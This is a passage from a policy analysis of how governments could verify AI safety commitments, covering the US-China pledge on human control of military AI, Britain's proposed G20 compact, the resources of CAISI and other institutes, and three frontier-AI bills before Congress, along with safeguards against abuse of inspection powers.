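To check the November understanding, a verifier would need to know whether a person took part in each decision to launch a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said how they would monitor this, and still have to decide what counts as "major" and how much human participation is enough. Even with better definitions, no known method could verify the promise. From outside, a strike looks the same whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved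 it in two seconds. Records of the decision would be among an army's most closely guarded secrets, and the army could write them afterwards.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, and each would require different evidence.

- **Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.** This is the easiest to verify, because the experts can report whether a developer gave them access.
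- **Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.** Auditors can check this in part by comparing a company's reports with its internal records.
- **AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong.** Testers can check whether a shutdown control works in a given situation, but no known method verifies the whole claim. The AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.
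- **The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.** Surveys can measure confidence, but "a force for good" is too vague to verify.

Most of these guardrails concern companies, so each government could check its own companies. Other countries would need to know whether those checks were honest. Governments could exchange audit reports or let each other's evaluators take part, which would raise the problem of espionage again. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. These standards could make some of the wording precise enough to test. American support is doubtful. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI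 tipping point* (2026).

### Agreements that need little checking

Some analysts think that verification matters less for the US-China talks than this history suggests. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation over limits on AI models. The two governments can reduce some risks without such limits, for example by sharing information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from exchanging tests and safeguards, since either might make the next breakthrough in safety. If China shares a test for dangerous biological knowledge, American researchers can run it to see whether it is useful. They can't tell whether China kept a better test secret, but they are no worse off for having this one.

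States have also made binding agreements with little or no cooperative verification. In the early twentieth century, naval powers limited their fleets without inspections because they thought nobody could hide a naval build-up. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification protocol partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. States were less willing to take this risk with chemical weapons, and waited decades for a solution to the verification problem before agreeing to a ban.

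How much evidence of compliance a state needs depends on how much it would lose if the other side cheated. If a rival never uses an incident hotline, the state that set it up loses almost nothing. A state that stopped training frontier models while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead, so it would need much stronger evidence before agreeing to stop.

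## What a government needs in order to verify

To gather such evidence, a government needs people who know how to test a claim, a law that gives them access, and someone with authority to act on the result. The table divides these needs into six parts.

| Part | What it is for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Designing tests, drawing out a model's full ability, finding gaps in a developer's argument | Officials rely on whatever evidence the developer picks |
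| Legal power to demand evidence | Getting logs, unreleased models and interviews from a company that would rather refuse | Testers see only what companies choose to show them |
| Secure facilities and compute | Running secret tests on secret weights | Tests run on the developer's servers, where it could record the questions |
| Classified threat knowledge | Judging whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon | Testers may confuse dangerous answers with harmless ones |
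| Speed | Finishing before the model is released | The result arrives after thousands of people have the weights |
| A duty to act on the result | Turning a finding into a delay, a restriction or a penalty | The finding changes nothing |

The last two parts affect each other. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to finish evaluations on time.

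Suppose CAISI had two teams, each evaluation took one team 30 days, and the deadline was also 30 days. The teams could evaluate 24 models a year, which might be enough for about five frontier developers if submissions were spread evenly. But if three developers submitted models in the same week, one model would be released untested. A developer with something to hide could wait for a busy week to submit. Requiring every release to wait for its test would prevent this, but an understaffed agency could then delay releases across the whole industry.

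The American AI Security Act, a bill from November 2026, has a similar loophole. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and to information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could proceed if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

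### Which institutes can compel a developer

Unlike CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office has the legal backing to force a developer to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules cover models that a developer places on the European market, so a model used only inside a laboratory in California may not be covered.

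The UK's institute has shown more technical skill than legal power. It built the hardest public test of AI hacking, and Milton reports that it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. It recruits people from American developers for a period of public service. But it depends on invitations, so it could not insist on access when Anthropic left it out of the testing of Fable 5.1.

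CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. It cannot stop a release itself, but its parent, the Commerce Department, can do so through export controls, as it did in June. Taylor, who helped to set up the American programme in 2023, writes that its evaluators should have worked inside the frontier companies but had neither the money nor the access. In August 2026 Taylor judged that this had not changed. CAISI also lost two prominent staff members that summer, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

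The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for that budget, or about $457,000 per person including equipment and other costs. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50–100 million. These figures are proposals, not CAISI's current resources.

The formula for the value of a check gives a rough idea of whether $84 million is a lot. In the earlier example, with a potential loss of $1 billion, each check saved about $29 million on average before its own cost. Three such checks a year would pay for the whole agency. This result depends on the example's made-up numbers and on officials acting on what CAISI finds.

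IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to station staff inside the frontier companies. IFP also expects that managing a sudden acceleration in AI research would require much more than $84 million.

### Three ways to organise the work

A government can do the checking itself. Khan thinks this could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors to examine about five companies. The government would need several things it now lacks, including access to the models, the latest methods and staff as skilled as the developers' own. The June draft of a federal AI bill would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale.

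A government could also license private verifiers. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such licences, argues that this avoids writing a single test into a statute, where it would soon go out of date. But Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

A government can also fund tools for others to use, such as network taps or software for rerunning part of a training run. A good tool helps auditors, companies and foreign governments, and its designers don't need access to anyone's secrets. But having a tap doesn't give anyone the right to install it in a data centre, so this option supplements the other two.

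Combining all three makes sense because the facts differ. Private researchers can attack the safeguards of a public model, and a licensed auditor can read a cooperative company's records. Three kinds of fact need a government:

- **Whether an answer adds to a secret danger.** Only people with clearances can compare a model's advice on weapons with classified knowledge. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this do not exist in usable form, and that sharing the intelligence may be harder than collecting it.
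- **What an uncooperative company is hiding.** A private auditor can report that the company refused to hand over its logs. Investigators with a court order can seize them.
- **What a rival state is doing in secret.** IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power as they track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It proposes a joint unit for China's technology industry, with analysts who can see intercepted communications and informants' reports together.

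A government can have the right to know such a fact and still be unable to find it, even with a court order, if nobody kept the relevant log.

### Paying for tools that are not ready

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry. The consortium would decide which facts to verify and by when, fund engineers, and build a pilot data centre in which all the methods work together. IFP says private donors could run it alone, but expects that only the government could get the leading companies to cooperate closely.

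Hardware is a large part of the expense. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP suggests that AI and cloud companies donate machines so that researchers could test verification equipment and try to break it.

Its most useful proposal is a cheating contest. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt (up to about 800 chips at the power figures used earlier), run real AI work on it, and sign mock agreements about how it may use its chips. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved someone else had broken one. The contest would provide evidence, which the field mostly lacks, of how often a method misses a violation when a skilled opponent is trying to hide it. A state would put more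 effort into cheating than a contest team would, so the contest would still overstate detection rates.

IFP also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It cites Project Vela, which developed ways to verify the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests.

Milton's smaller proposal for Britain would create a verification team inside the AI Security Institute. Milton estimates that a £10 million project would put the country in the lead. Less than £15 million has gone into technical work on verifying international AI agreements so far, so the project would increase the total by at least two-thirds. Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers in the field worldwide, while IFP counts barely 50 people, even by optimistic measures.

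The institute could start by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise training as inference, which would not require funding anyone. It would then award grants and run joint experiments with companies and other governments. Milton recalls that between 1988 and 1990 Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to learn whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. British data centres could host similar trials. Milton's company, Amodo, could win some of this work, so the government should get a cost estimate from someone else. The mock inspections are a good idea whoever builds the equipment, because they would show British officials what an inspector learns by accident.

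### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place, but they differ in who would do the checking.

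| Bill | Who examines the model | What the state could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Whether a company follows its own safety framework, and whether a verifier finds its precautions adequate | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers, before the government approves a release | Whether a model meets the conditions for approval | The government does not test the model itself |
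| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Whether a model meets government standards before the company uses it internally or releases it | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as she and a Republican colleague introduced it in July. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies above a certain size would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own framework. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

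That access would let a verifier check many of the narrow claims discussed above. But the verifier must apply a much broader standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a disaster, so two honest verifiers could examine the same records and disagree.

The July version also gave the new regulator few resources. According to the LessWrong analysis, it created the office in a single line of definitions, with no funding and no special power to hire, but required it to write several sets of regulations within 180 days. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years. Trahan published a revised outline in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add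 disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that danger more directly. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would let CAISI require a developer to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

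Limits on inputs would be easier to verify than limits on growth in capabilities, as with agreements between states. Evaluators would need an agreed scale for capabilities before they could enforce a limit on growth, and a developer could make growth look slower by putting less effort into drawing out its newest model's abilities.

The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once. But if most of the testing starts 18 months later, the Commerce Secretary would at first have to use that power with little more information than officials have today. States may move sooner. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by California's governor proposed emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors inside laboratories, and the governor-elect promised to start work on its recommendations in January. Illinois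 will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

### The argument that licensing already exists

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement for new models, but that same month export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Developers that have seen this happen will want officials' approval before they release a powerful model, even though the order doesn't require it.

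The pressure has since widened to audits. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but this deadline does not settle what the auditors may see.

The comparison with licensing fairly describes the developers' position, except that an applicant for an ordinary licence knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House shared its draft standards with the frontier companies in July but had not published them by the end of the month. Informal pressure can stop a release quickly, but it is a poor way to verify anything because officials need not say which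 claim they doubt or what evidence would satisfy them. A formal licence could correct that, provided the law set out the tests and the agency had the staff to run them on time.

### Preventing abuse

Companies' most common complaint is that inspectors could leak trade secrets. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that audits and data-sharing under the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. The usual remedy is to let a company redact what it publishes, but Khan observes that the redaction categories in OpenAI's plan are broad enough to hide almost anything. Companies should therefore file the full version confidentially with a regulator, and an independent party should settle disputes over redactions. Clean teams and secure enclaves can further limit what each inspector sees.

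Officials could also use a finding, or the threat of one, against a company they dislike. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, four months before it imposed the export controls. Anthropic has since shown lawmakers a draft bill that would require a federal judge's order to halt a model and allow only the Commerce Department to request one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an interest in making such orders hard to get.

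The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model before a court reviews the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expire after 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order. This design is better for a fast-moving danger because a model's weights can spread while a judge considers the case. The bill would also forbid other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds, but it would not stop them from citing other grounds, such as foreign access, or from cancelling a contract.

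Examiners can also become too close to the companies they examine. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the party that knows most about the technology. She proposes the ordinary procedure for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, takes comments from anyone and explains its decision. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on private verifiers' independence from the industry. Taylor objects to a standards body funded by the frontier companies because it would put the measuring inside the institutions being measured.

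Public agencies can also have conflicts of interest. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though an open investigation is not proof of wrongdoing. All three bills would put the new regulator in Lutnick's department, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, he would also choose its head without a Senate vote. Senate confirmation, a fixed term and a ban on holding shares in the companies under review would make the regulator less dependent on the Secretary.

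Monitoring built for AI developers could also turn into surveillance of their customers. A tap on a data centre's cables picks up people's private conversations along with evidence about training, and both would interest an intelligence agency. The safest remedy is technical. A tap that passes on only hashes, or a test that returns only a yes or no, gives an agency very little data to misuse. Legal limits on what an agency may keep are also necessary, but they can be slow to take effect. Section 702, which allowed surveillance of foreigners' communications through American companies, lapsed in June 2026, yet Lau and colleagues expect agencies to continue under existing approvals until March 2027.

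Finally, the government buys AI from the companies it would examine. A presidential memorandum in June told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, so the NSA would be judging the danger of hacking abilities it may want to use. An agency has a reason to overlook faults in a model it depends on, and its suppliers have a reason to keep officials happy. IFP's plan could add to the problem by letting CAISI sign contracts with frontier companies and subsidise some of their safety research. Different people should do the testing and the buying, and the testers should not need the buyers' permission to report a bad result.

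Governments can also use their buying power, which requires no new law. Taylor suggests that agencies refuse to buy an AI system unless the seller shows which properties were checked, by what method, and how uncertain the results are. NIST has validated cryptographic products for federal buyers since 1995, and Taylor credits that scheme with creating a market for trustworthy products. A few pilot purchases could start the same practice for AI, but governments would learn nothing from them about models that developers don't offer for sale.
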